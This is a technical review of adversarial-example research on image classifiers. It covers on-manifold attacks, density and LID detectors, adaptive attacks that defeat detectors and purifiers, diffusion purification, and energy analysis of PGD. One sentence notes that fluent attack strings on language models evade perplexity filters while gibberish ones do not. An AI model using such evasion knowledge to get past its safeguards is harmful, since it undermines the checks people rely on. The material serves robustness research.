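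Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, tested how sharply the damage from a perturbation of fixed length depends on its direction. They found the PGD attack direction for each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, drew 100 random directions of the same length, and turned gradually from each random direction towards the attack. For most images the random directions did no harm. Accuracy then dropped abruptly during the turn, on average falling from 75% to 25% over roughly a ninth of it. By dimension count, the random and PGD perturbations move an image almost equally far off any low-dimensional surface.

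### Attacks confined to the learned surface

To attack a picture without leaving the learned manifold, Stutz and colleagues changed its code instead of its pixels:

max over ζ of L( f(dec(z + ζ)), y ), with each entry of ζ at most 0.3

Here f is the classifier and L is its loss. Changing the code can turn a 5 into a real 6, and a classifier that labels it "6" is then correct. They therefore trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class, with codes of ten numbers, so that the decoder for 5s would produce only 5s.

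These attacks were much harder to find than ordinary ones, but they existed on every dataset. They made visibly meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. On CelebA the faces were often unrealistic because the VAE-GAN was not good enough.

The paper's main experiment varied the number of training pictures from 250 to 40,000, with five networks at each size. On-manifold attacks succeeded less often as the test error fell. The link was clear on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed, and for simple fully connected networks it stayed near 100% whatever the test error. Stutz and colleagues conclude that robustness on the manifold is essentially generalization, the ability to label new pictures correctly.

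This is partly true by definition, since an on-manifold attack is a search for plausible pictures that the network gets wrong. But a search can find errors that random testing misses, as Gilmer and colleagues showed with two spheres. Those spheres have 499 dimensions, whereas the FONTS manifold has six once the typeface and letter are fixed. In six dimensions, a low test error makes a nearby mistake less likely. The link between test error and on-manifold robustness may well be weaker for photographs.

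Adversarial training can also use on-manifold attacks. Stutz and colleagues searched for the worst latent code near each training picture and trained on the picture it produced. On FONTS this reduced test error substantially, especially with few training pictures. The gain was smaller on EMNIST and faded on Fashion-MNIST, where the VAE-GANs were less accurate. On both datasets, training against the worst small rotation, shift, shear or scaling restored the gain and worked better than applying the same transformations at random. None of these methods made the networks more robust to ordinary attacks.

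When they replaced the class-specific models with a single VAE-GAN for all classes, many attacked images crossed into another true class, even under a tighter limit of 0.1, so their original labels were wrong. Training on the attacked images with their original labels gave slightly lower test accuracy than normal training.

On FONTS, ordinary adversarial training needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many training images as normal training to reach the same accuracy. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the network having to learn the noise-like patterns off the manifold as well as the letters.

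### A claim that on-manifold attacks are stronger

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*. They tested two kinds of on-manifold attack and report that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones, on both standard and adversarially trained networks.

They make the first, which they call generative adversarial examples (Gen-AE), by changing the latent code of a generative model, much as Stutz and colleagues did. They used a VAE that takes the class as an extra input for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and StyleGAN, a stronger image generator, for ImageNet. The table lists their networks' accuracy.

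| Dataset and training | Clean pictures | PGD on the pixels | PGD on the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 98.8% | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| MNIST, trained on pixel attacks | 98.7% | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| MNIST, trained on code attacks | 98.6% | 2.1% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on pixel attacks | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on code attacks | 78.9% | 3.2% | 26.7% |
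| ImageNet, standard | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet, trained on pixel attacks | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| ImageNet, trained on code attacks | 78.1% | 0.0% | 27.5% |

Training against one kind of attack gave little or no protection against the other. The difference in protection was large and consistent across datasets. This agrees with Stutz and colleagues, who found that on-manifold training did not improve ordinary robustness.

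The ranking of the attacks is much less certain. On standard networks, the attack on the code did more damage than the pixel attacks for CIFAR-10 but less for MNIST and ImageNet. The ranking also depends on the attacks' budgets, which aren't comparable. The pixel attacks could change each pixel by 0.3, 8/255 or 4/255, depending on the dataset, while the limits on the code were 1, 0.1 and 0.02, which Xiao and colleagues chose by looking at the quality of the generated pictures. They acknowledge that the resulting pictures can lie far from the originals, because a small change to the code can cause a large change to the picture.

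The comparison also lacks a control, because the results don't include accuracy on reconstructed pictures with no attack. An attack on the code starts by encoding and decoding the picture, which alters it before any attack. The paper says that its CIFAR-10 model was not good enough and that small changes to the code gave blurred pictures. Part of the fall to 3.4% could therefore come from the classifier failing on blurred reconstructions.

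### Equal budgets along principal components

The second kind, eigenspace adversarial examples (Eigen-AE), avoids both problems. Xiao and colleagues computed the principal components of each class. They restricted one attack to the directions with the most variance, which stand in for the manifold, and another to the directions with the least. Both attacks had the same limit on total perturbation length, and neither needed a decoder.

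On a standard CIFAR-10 network, an attack confined to the 500 highest-variance directions reduced accuracy to 12%, and one confined to the 500 lowest-variance directions reduced it to 22%. An unrestricted attack reduced it to about 5%. Since the two subspaces have the same number of dimensions, the difference shows that the network was more sensitive to changes in the directions where the images vary more.

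This result is compatible with attacks that leave the manifold almost at a right angle. An unrestricted attack can add up small effects over the many directions off the manifold, so it lies mostly off the manifold even if each direction along the manifold has a larger effect. It is less clear how far the result applies to the manifold itself, because five hundred directions are many more than most estimates of its dimension, and the directions in which a class varies as a whole do not necessarily run along the manifold at a particular image.

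The figures for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network are unreliable. The paper reports accuracies of 58.74% and 66.43% under attacks confined to 1,000 directions, but the sentence giving them contradicts itself about which figure is for the high-variance directions and which is for the low-variance ones. The paper also reports 73.22% under an unrestricted attack, which should reduce accuracy at least as much as a restricted attack with the same budget. The unrestricted search may have been poor, or the budgets may have differed. The network's clean accuracy is also higher than the standard network's (95.71% against 92.14%), although adversarial training usually lowers it.

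Xiao and colleagues explain their findings with a model in which the pictures of a class follow a bell curve with its own variance λ in each direction. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the picture, so a step of length d away from the centre raises it by d²/(2λ), which is infinite in directions where the data never vary. An attack that maximises this loss favours the directions of least variance, and they conclude that ordinary attacks, and adversarial training that uses them, neglect the manifold. But an attack can make a picture improbable without making a classifier mislabel it. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, the low-variance directions were less effective, the opposite of what the model predicts.

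They also attacked real images after adversarial training and found that the attacked set had more variance than the clean set in the lowest-variance directions. Independent noise would also do this, because it adds the same amount of variance in every direction, and the increase is proportionally largest where the variance was small.

A CIFAR-10 network trained on attacks confined to the top 100 principal components reached 96.17% test accuracy, the best of the subspace runs. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, the same method only matched standard training. In the Gen-AE experiments, training on code attacks raised clean accuracy by about 3 points on ImageNet but lowered it by about 13 on CIFAR-10. The generalization benefit that Stutz and colleagues found on letters and digits seems to depend heavily on how good the learned manifold is.

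### When the ruler is coarser than the attack

Generative models may not reproduce even a clean image closely enough to measure an attack. The autoencoders in the dimpled manifold paper had this problem on all three datasets. The table compares their reconstruction errors with the average length of an unrestricted attack, calculated from the distances the paper gives for attacks along the surface.

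| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack length | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Average distance from picture to reconstruction | 2.1 | 7.88 | 38.8 |
| Ratio | 2 | 26 | 260 |

If a clean CIFAR-10 picture lies 7.88 from the learned surface, an attack of length 0.30 can only move it to a distance between 7.58 and 8.18. An attack perpendicular to the line between the picture and its reconstruction increases the distance by only 0.006. The distances of clean pictures will vary by far more than that, so distance to this surface can't show whether a picture is adversarial.

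The true gap may be smaller, because the paper also reports mean squared errors of 0.00003 for MNIST and 0.0001 for the other two datasets. If those are averages per pixel value, the distances can be at most about 0.15 for MNIST, 0.55 for CIFAR-10 and 3.9 for ImageNet, which contradicts the figures in the table. Even then, the reconstruction error is larger than the attack perturbation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

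One way around this problem is to use only the directions of the learned surface and apply them at the original picture. The dimpled manifold paper did this with its autoencoders, and Stutz and colleagues did something similar by passing the nearest-neighbour subspace through the test picture. Both methods put the clean picture on the surface, so its distance is zero. When Stutz and colleagues instead centred the subspace on the average of the neighbours, clean test pictures also had non-zero distances, but attacked ones were visibly further away. This still couldn't serve as a detector, because the calculation uses the clean original as well as the attacked picture.

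The method avoids the reconstruction error, but it relies on an assumption that nobody can check on photographs, namely that the surface has the same orientation at the original picture as at a reconstruction 26 attack lengths away.

### Diffusion models as a newer ruler

Diffusion models generate much sharper pictures than VAEs, but they too change an attacked picture more than the attack did. They learn to remove noise from pictures in many small steps, and one can pass an attacked picture through such a model by adding some noise and then removing it. Liu and Wei found that CIFAR-10 pictures attacked at the 8/255 budget were about 1.1 from their clean originals before this process and between 2.8 and 3.6 afterwards, depending on the version of the method. Pictures with random noise instead of an attack also ended up further from their originals.

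The model's output for a picture also depends on the random noise added along the way. Starting from one clean picture and varying only that noise, Liu and Wei got outputs about 3.3 from their common centre. A diffusion model of this kind therefore doesn't give a single closest point on the manifold.

Some other recent measurements use a classifier's representation, so they don't give a distance from the data manifold. *NatADiff* (2025) steers a diffusion model towards pictures that a classifier mislabels. In two-dimensional plots of network features, its pictures form clusters between those of the true class and the target class. Such plots distort distances, so they illustrate where the pictures fall but don't measure it. Salvatore and colleagues measured how far pictures are from the region that a network labels "truck" with high confidence. Across their networks, natural pictures of other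 classes were only slightly closer to that region than random static was. The classifier defines the region, which need not contain any pictures of real trucks.

Liu and Wei held the random noise fixed, which made the diffusion model a deterministic function, and measured how much of a small change to the input remained in the output. Random changes of length 1.00 shrank to 0.24 on average. They attribute the shrinkage to directions off the manifold, while changes along the manifold largely remain.

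The shrinkage gives a rough count of the directions that the model treats as part of the manifold. If a function kept k of the 3,072 directions intact and erased the rest, a random change would shrink to √(k/3,072) of its length. In one version of the method, changes shrank to 0.55 of their length when the model added and removed 10 steps of noise, and to 0.20 with 150 steps, which correspond to about 940 and 120 directions. These are effective numbers at best, because a real diffusion model shrinks directions to varying degrees rather than erasing them. But the two counts differ by a factor of more than seven for the same network and pictures, so whether a change to a picture counts as off the manifold depends on how much noise the experimenter chose to add.

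## Density measured by a separate generative model, and inputs corrected with one

Random noise moves a picture about as far off an approximate manifold as an attack does, so distance from the manifold doesn't distinguish attacked inputs from noisy ones, but density might. If an attack moves a picture into a region where real pictures are rare, a density model fitted only to clean pictures should give the result a low score, whatever the attack was. Several groups tested this in 2017 and 2018 by building detectors.

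### Density among hidden features

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assumed that attacked inputs lie off the data manifold and looked for a score that would reveal it. They didn't estimate density over pixels. They ran each picture through the classifier under attack and took the activations of its last hidden layer, φ(x), because they expected the manifold of each class to have a simpler shape there. If the classifier gives the picture the label t, its score is

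K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²), summed over the training pictures xᵢ with label t

Kernel density estimation places a small bump of width σ on every training picture and adds up the heights of the bumps at x. The result is isolated spikes if σ is too small, and everything blurs together if it is too large.

The score is only partly separate from the classifier, since its features come from the attacked network. It is somewhere between an independent density model and an energy computed from the network's own logits. It also uses only training pictures with the predicted label. If an attack makes the network label a cat as a dog, a low score means that the network's features for that picture are unlike its features for training dogs. This is a weaker claim than saying that the picture is rare among all pictures. When Feinman and colleagues attacked a few MNIST digits, the density for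 the original class fell while the density for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the point where the label changed.

They combined this score with a measure of uncertainty, how much the network's output varies when random units are switched off. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that the detector rates a random attacked picture as more suspicious than a random unattacked one; guessing gives 50%. Half of the unattacked pictures contained random noise matched in size to the attacks, so a detector couldn't succeed just by noticing that a picture had been altered. The combined detector had an AUC of 92.6% on MNIST, 90.2% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 85.5% on CIFAR-10.

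### Local dimension

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, argued that density can miss an attack. In their two-dimensional illustration, a normal point and an attacked one have the same kernel density, 0.92, and the same number of neighbours nearby. The points differ in local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, which describes how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a surface of m dimensions, doubling the distance multiplies the number of neighbours by 2 to the power m. The estimate uses the distances r₁, r₂, ..., r_k to the k nearest neighbours:

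LID(x) = −1 / ( average of log(rᵢ / r_k) )

The normal point in the illustration has an LID of about 1.5, and the attacked point about 4.4.

Moving a point off the surface where the data lie can raise this number. Suppose the data lie evenly along a line and x is at height h above it. The amount of data within distance r of x is proportional to √(r² − h²), which gives a local dimension of r²/(r² − h²). At r = 1.1h this is 5.8, although the data are one-dimensional. At r = 5h it is 1.04, so the effect almost disappears when the neighbours are much further from x than the line is.

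Ma and colleagues computed LID at every layer of the network and trained a simple classifier on the results. The table compares detection on CIFAR-10. The repeated-step attack is an early form of PGD, and the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the input.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Attacked pictures with lower kernel density than their originals, Feinman and colleagues | Kernel density AUC, Ma and colleagues | LID AUC, Ma and colleagues |
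|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 70.1% | 64.9% | 82.4% |
| Repeated steps, stopped at the first error | 76.4% | 68.4% | 82.5% |
| Repeated steps, continued past it | 98.8% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| A few pixels changed at a time | 91.5% | 85.8% | 95.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 92.4% | 91.4% | 98.9% |

About 30% of the pictures attacked with one gradient step had a higher kernel density than their clean originals, even though the attack was not designed to evade the detector. The network labelled only 7% of all the one-step attacked pictures correctly, so it must have mislabelled most of those with higher density.

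LID is the better detector, but it probably does not detect departures from the image manifold. On CIFAR-10 it distinguished adversarial images only in the last, fully connected layers, and it worked best on the final output probabilities. It did not work in pixel space, presumably because an adversarial perturbation is much smaller than the distance between two different photographs.

The sampling also affects LID. Ma and colleagues took the 20 nearest neighbours from a random batch of 100 training pictures, which contains only about 10 pictures of each CIFAR-10 class, so at least half of the neighbours usually come from other classes. If a network assigns almost all the probability to the correct class for every clean picture, a clean picture of a dog has about 10 neighbours at a distance of roughly 0.01 in output probabilities and 10 at 1.41, which gives an LID of 0.4. An attacked picture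 with outputs of 60% dog and 40% cat is 0.57 from the dogs and 0.85 from the cats, which gives an LID of 4.9. A high LID at this layer may therefore mean only that the network's output is split between classes. Split outputs can't fully explain the results, because attacks that continued well past the first error were the easiest to detect. But Ma and colleagues discarded the test pictures that the network mislabelled without any attack, so their results don't show whether the score separates attacks from ordinary mistakes.

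### PixelCNN likelihood

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, used a density model that has nothing to do with the classifier. PixelCNN goes through a picture in reading order and, for each channel value, gives a probability to each of the 256 possible values on the basis of those before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole picture. Song and colleagues trained it on clean pictures only and expressed the result in bits per dimension:

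BPD(x) = −log₂ p(x) / 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 picture

A high value means low likelihood. Clean CIFAR-10 test pictures average about 3.0.

Song and colleagues turned likelihood into a test by ranking each new picture among the N training pictures. If T training pictures have a likelihood no higher than the new picture's, its p-value is (T + 1)/(N + 1). A tiny p-value therefore means that the picture is less likely than almost all the training pictures. Clean test pictures had p-values spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should. Pictures attacked at the 8/255 budget had systematically lower likelihoods for all four attacks tested. The paper shows the detection results as curves and gives no AUC. They conclude that attacked inputs mainly lie in low-probability regions, and that classifiers fail there for lack of training data.

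Random noise also raises the score, but it lowers the classifier's accuracy much less than adversarial perturbations do. Of 10,000 clean test images, 175 had more than 4.5 bits per dimension. After Song and colleagues added random noise with the same 8/255 budget, 9,874 did. A rise from 3.0 to 4.5 bits per dimension, across 3,072 dimensions, makes an image about 10^1,387 times less likely under the model. The noise reduced the classifier's accuracy only from 92.0% to 87.3%.

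Any good density model must assign much lower likelihood to pictures with noise like this than to clean ones. The noise in each channel takes one of 17 equally likely whole-number values, from −8 to 8, and the clean picture can't be used to predict which. Describing each value takes log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits, so no model can average less than 4.1 bits per dimension on the noisy pictures, apart from small effects at the darkest and brightest values.

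The size of the change in the score also didn't match the harm to the classifier. Detection worked best on random noise and the two gradient attacks, which change most channels by a large part of the budget. It worked less well on the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool, which search for small changes. At the 8/255 budget, the classifier's accuracy was 87% under random noise, 6% under DeepFool and 0% under Carlini-Wagner. The score seems mostly to measure how much noise-like change a picture contains.

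Song and colleagues reply that robustness to noise comes from the design of the network, not from the data. They describe a modified classifier that gives a random label to any picture above 4.5 bits per dimension. It would get about 90.6% of clean pictures right and only 11.0% of noisy ones. Their point about low density is fair, because the training data don't constrain what a classifier does there. This explains why errors are possible, but not why real networks make them on attacked pictures and so rarely on noisy ones that are at least as improbable.

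The detectors based on hidden features separate attacks from noise because they use the attacked network's own representation, which an attack changes much more than noise does. PixelCNN's score is independent of that network and shows little difference between the two. The evidence that attacked inputs are special therefore comes from scores that depend on the classifier.

### Attacks that take the detector into account

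All these figures are for attacks that ignore the detector. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors from seven papers and broke all of them. For each one, they chose a loss function that made the attack fool both the detector and the classifier. According to Ma and colleagues, adding the kernel density score to the attack's objective made detection substantially harder. Carlini and Wagner conclude that the properties people had believed to be intrinsic to adversarial examples are not.

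Ma and colleagues tried the same approach on their own detector. Their attack minimised

‖x − x′‖² + α · ( classification loss + LID loss )

where x′ is the attacked picture and α balances the size of the change against its effect. It failed on every picture when the detector used all layers, and on 95.7% of CIFAR-10 pictures when it used one. Such a failure may only mean that the search was poor. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, report that others had already got past the same detector with no special objective, just by using more confident attacks, which continue until the wrong label leads by a set margin in the logits.

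Lu and colleagues then trained the detector on the same attack at the same margin as in the test, which should favour the detector. On CIFAR-10 it caught 89% of Carlini-Wagner attacks with a margin of 0 but only 43% with a margin of 20. Even with a margin of 0, it caught 43% of attacks made with a related method that favours changing few pixels. When they trained it on a mixture of margins, detection stayed below 45% throughout. They also made attacked digits against a different network and transferred them to the target. The most confident of these reduced the target's accuracy to less than 2%, and the detector caught about 31% of them. Lu and colleagues don't say how many clean pictures the detector flagged at these settings. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes that Carlini and Wagner had asked for false-positive rates alongside detection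 rates.

An attack can fool a network while keeping the density score high, so a low score is a by-product of certain attacks, not a requirement for success. The new attacked inputs may still have low density under the true distribution of pictures. The kernel score depends on a neural network's features, and an attack can exploit errors in those features just as it exploits errors in the classifier. A picture that passes the detector may be as rare as before and have a wrong density estimate. Either way, the detection figures can't show that attacked inputs in general are improbable.

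### Foreign pictures with higher likelihood

Independent density models have a further problem, which the first section mentioned when discussing Glow. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained density models on one dataset and scored images from another. The table gives their results, in bits per dimension, for Glow, a model that computes exact likelihoods.

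| Glow trained on | Test pictures from the same set | Pictures from a foreign set |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (SVHN) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST) |

The model trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles assigned a higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 pictures. The difference was more than a bit per pixel channel, or a factor of about 10 to the power 994 for a whole picture. The scores shifted systematically, so a few odd pictures don't explain the result. PixelCNN and a VAE showed the same effect. However, a Glow trained on house numbers didn't assign a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 pictures.

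Nalisnick and colleagues suspected that the higher scores came from the term in Glow's formula that measures how much the model stretches the space around a picture. To remove the term's influence, they built a version that stretches space equally everywhere, but pictures from outside the training dataset still scored higher. For models of this kind, they attributed the gap to the location and variance of the two datasets and to the model's curvature.

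This undermines the inference that an input with high likelihood belongs to the data distribution. Song and colleagues compared attacking a classifier to training it on MNIST and testing it on house numbers. But a rank test like theirs, applied to a density model trained on CIFAR-10, would not flag house numbers as unusual. The same finding also makes low likelihood harder to interpret. If likelihood largely reflects how smooth and predictable a picture is, an attacked picture of a clear sky could easily get a higher likelihood than a clean photograph of leaves.

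The comparison with a change of dataset is also weak because, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples*, the usual techniques for reducing the effect of covariate shift in deep networks don't help against attacks. Covariate shift means that the inputs at test time follow a different distribution from those in training.

For text, the corresponding score is perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the words low probability. Some attacks on language models add a string found by automatic search. The string is usually gibberish, so its perplexity is very high and a simple threshold detects it. Attacks written in fluent sentences have about the same perplexity as ordinary requests, so the threshold misses them.

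### Correcting the input

Detection studies show only which scores correlate with attacks. Purification is closer to an experiment because it changes the supposed cause. If a classifier errs on an attacked picture because the picture lies off the manifold, moving the picture back onto the manifold should restore the correct label. *NAPPure* (2025) describes this as the idea behind typical purification methods, which estimate the density of pictures, or its gradient, and use the estimate to update the input.

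In PixelDefend, an early example, Song and colleagues tried to replace each input with the most likely picture within a fixed distance of it, at most 16 levels per channel on CIFAR-10. Finding that picture exactly is infeasible, and a standard gradient method mostly made pictures less likely. So they went through the channels in reading order and set each to its most likely value under PixelCNN within the allowed range. The corrected pictures were more likely than the attacked ones, and p-values barely distinguished corrected Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool pictures from clean ones.

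At the 8/255 budget, purification raised a standard network's accuracy under the strongest of Song and colleagues' attacks from 0% to 46%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 92% to 85%. Adding a simple form of adversarial training and a threshold that left likely pictures unchanged raised accuracy under the strongest attack to 70%. These attacks targeted the classifier without the purifier. Song and colleagues also tried to attack the whole system, but the gradient vanished as it passed back through PixelCNN. They made 100 attempts over about ten hours, and none succeeded.

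In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked the whole system and reduced a network's accuracy from 95% on clean images to 9% at the same budget. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make it more robust. To get around missing gradients, they introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real purifier on the picture but replaces it with a simpler function when computing the gradient, often one that returns its input unchanged.

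Under this attack, the purifier still replaced every pixel value with the most likely one in range, but the classifier mislabelled the resulting pictures. Moving pictures towards higher PixelCNN likelihood therefore restores the correct label unless the attack was designed with the purifier in mind, in which case it mostly fails.

### Diffusion purification

PixelCNN was a weak model by later standards, and one could blame it for the failure. Diffusion models represent pictures much better. A method called DiffPure, which *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) summarises, purifies a picture by adding noise and then removing it with such a model. Adding t steps of noise amounts to

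x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

where ε is random noise and a falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows. The model then works back one step at a time. At each step it predicts the noise in the picture, subtracts part of it and, in the standard version, adds a little fresh noise. Because the added noise is much larger than the attack, it should wash the attack out.

In theory, enough noise makes attacked and clean pictures statistically alike, and a perfect denoising model then turns both into samples from the data distribution. *NADD* (2026) points out that this doesn't guarantee a sample of the original class. For example, suppose the data has only two points, −1 and +1, which are equally common and belong to different classes. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added to +1 and a perfect model removes it, the result is −1 about 3% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1, this rises to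 about 22%. The result is always on the data distribution, even when its class is wrong. The noise therefore has to be strong enough to remove the attack but weak enough to preserve the content.

In its first evaluation, DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) later reached almost the same accuracy, 70.69%, by adversarial training on images from a diffusion model. But Liu and Wei list three re-evaluations of diffusion purification with much lower robust accuracies of 46.84%, 45.83% and 16.8%.

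Part of the difficulty is that the gradient has to pass through the entire denoising process. BPDA avoids this, but it relies on the purifier hardly changing its input. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that blurring and JPEG compression leave clean pictures nearly unchanged, while diffusion models make larger, structured changes. BPDA therefore works much less well against diffusion purifiers, and high accuracy under it is weak evidence that they are robust.

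### How much of the robustness comes from randomness

The 16.8% came from an evaluation that controlled the purifier's random noise. A diffusion purifier draws new noise every time it runs, so an attack computed with one draw is tested against another. The standard remedy is to average the gradient over many draws. Liu and Wei argue that this isn't enough, because the averaged attack targets an average purifier while the test uses a single one. They measured how similar the attacks' directions were, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Attacks made with two different draws scored 0.08, and an averaged attack scored only 0.17 against the best attack for a particular draw.

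They then used the same draw for the attack and the test. The table gives the purified classifiers' accuracy at budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures, new noise each time | 86.0% | 67.2% |
| Attacked, new noise each time | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| Attacked with averaged gradients, new noise each time | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| Attacked, same noise in attack and test | 23.7% | 29.5% |

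The ImageNet attacks used BPDA, so a better attack might lower those figures further.

A real attacker usually can't know the noise in advance, so accuracy with fresh noise may be the relevant measure for security, provided that the attack is as strong as possible. The last row is the relevant one for testing the manifold explanation. If the classifier failed only because its input was off the manifold, any draw of noise that returned the input to the manifold should restore the label, even if the attacker knew the draw. With a known draw, attacks still cause errors on nearly three-quarters of the CIFAR-10 pictures that the system otherwise labels correctly, although the classifier sees only the diffusion model's output.

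Such outputs may not be perfect samples, so one can still argue that the diffusion model fails to reach the manifold. But one could blame any purifier's failures on its model in the same way, which makes the explanation hard to test with purifiers.

### Where purified pictures end up

As the previous section described, Liu and Wei found that purified pictures lie further from their clean originals than the attacked pictures do, although DiffPure's developers wrote of recovering clean pictures from attacked ones. Pixel distance can mislead, since shifting a photograph by one pixel changes many values but hardly matters to the eye. Liu and Wei therefore also used the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures and follows human judgement more closely. Similarity to the clean originals fell from about 0.97 before purification to between 0.80 and 0.87 afterwards. *Shared Vulnerabilities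 in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* supports a similar view by mapping how purifiers respond to small changes. The purifiers more often suppressed or redirected a change than restored the response to the original picture.

The density explanation requires only that purified pictures as a group resemble clean ones, not that purification restore each original picture. Liu and Wei tested this with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two sets of pictures by the statistics of their features in a standard network. Purification brought attacked pictures closer to clean ones by this measure. But when they compared several purification methods with different amounts of noise, the methods that came closest weren't consistently the most robust.

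Robustness was higher when the purifier shrank small changes more strongly. The table lists the shrinkage from the previous section, measured with the noise fixed, and the accuracy under attack for the standard sampling method on CIFAR-10.

| Steps of noise added and removed | Length of a random change afterwards | Accuracy under attack, noise fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 42% | 1.0% |
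| 50 | 30% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 23% | 23.7% |
| 150 | 20% | 35.3% |

Two other sampling methods fell on the same curve. Liu and Wei explain the curve by how the classifier behaves without a purifier. If purification leaves 23% of the change an attack makes to a picture, an attack at 8/255 should do about as much harm as one at 1.8/255 on the classifier alone. They measured how large an attack each purified clean picture could withstand and used this to predict 26.0% accuracy for 100 steps, close to the 23.7% they measured. For the other two methods, they predicted 40.9% and 10.6% and measured 34.9% and 10.9%.

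This supports part of the off-manifold explanation. In a simplified model where the data follow a normal distribution, each step of size h towards higher density multiplies a change to the input by 1 − h/σ² in a direction where the data have variance σ². With h = 0.01, a change shrinks by 1% where the variance is 1 and by half where it is 0.02. Here, as in real diffusion models, the purifier mainly removes changes in directions where pictures hardly vary. Removing these changes helps, so attacks on standard networks must depend partly on those directions. But the purifier shrinks harmless random changes in the same way, and it helps about as much as one would expect from a smaller attack budget. It could therefore help even if attacked pictures were no less probable than noisy ones.

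## Energy computed from the attacked classifier's own outputs

The scores that separate attacked pictures from noisy ones come from the attacked network itself. The simplest is computed from the classifier's logits, without hidden features or a generative model. By one of the two energies, pictures attacked with ordinary PGD look more probable than clean pictures, the opposite of what Jiang and colleagues claim.

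### How an attack moves the two energies

The cross-entropy loss equals the joint energy of the true label minus the marginal energy. An untargeted PGD attack climbs this loss, so each step follows

∇L(x, y) = ∇E(x, y) − ∇E(x)

The first term raises the joint energy, which is the same as lowering the true label's logit. The second lowers the marginal energy. Low energy means high density, so −∇E(x) is the direction in which the network's own density rises fastest. An untargeted attack therefore partly moves the image towards inputs that are more probable under the network's energy.

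A targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen label t by moving the input x along −∇E(x, t) + ∇E(x). This lowers the target's joint energy E(x, t) and tends to raise the marginal energy E(x).

As noted in the first section, though, an attack only has to change the difference between the energies. For example, two attacks on a classifier with three labels could both make it predict the second label when the first is correct.

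| | Logits | Joint energy of the true label | Marginal energy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | 5, 1, 0 | −5 | −5.02 | 0.02 |
| Confident attack | 2, 9, 0 | −2 | −9.00 | 7.00 |
| Narrow attack | 2, 3, 0 | −2 | −3.35 | 1.35 |

The joint energy rises by 3 in both cases. The confident attack lowers the marginal energy by about 4, so the picture's density under the network's energy rises to about 53 times its original value. The narrow attack raises the marginal energy by about 1.7, so the density falls to about 19% of its original value.

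The sign depends mostly on the largest logit. *ETran* (2023), a paper on choosing pretrained networks, gives the identity

log of the top probability = top logit + E(x)

With ten labels, the top probability is at least 1/10, so the marginal energy is at most 2.3 below the negative of the top logit. For a confident prediction, the two are almost equal. The marginal energy gap therefore depends mainly on the wrong label's logit on the attacked picture and the true label's logit on the clean one. If the wrong label's logit is higher, the marginal energy falls.

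The marginal energy can therefore also rise and then fall during a single attack. Suppose the logits move in a straight line from (5, 1, 0) to (2, 9, 0). A quarter of the way along, they are (4.25, 3, 0), and the marginal energy has risen from −5.02 to −4.51 because the attack is lowering the true label's logit, which is still the largest. The predicted label changes a little over a third of the way along, when the marginal energy is −4.61. After that, the wrong label's logit is the largest and the attack keeps raising it, so the marginal energy falls to −9.00. An attack that stops soon after the label changes ends with the marginal energy near its peak.

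Suppose a targeted attack on the same picture aims for the third label. Logits of (2, 1, 4) lower the target's joint energy from 0 to −4 and raise the marginal energy to −4.17. Logits of (2, 1, 9) would lower both to −9.00, so a targeted attack can reduce the marginal energy too. But raising the target logit from 4 to 9 reduces the targeted loss by only 0.17, because that loss can't fall below zero. The untargeted loss has no upper limit and rises by 5.65 from the narrow to the confident attack above. Targeted attacks therefore tend to lower the marginal energy less, though not always, because PGD takes full-sized steps however small the gain. A targeted attack also can't switch to whichever wrong label is easiest to raise.

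### Lower energy under untargeted PGD

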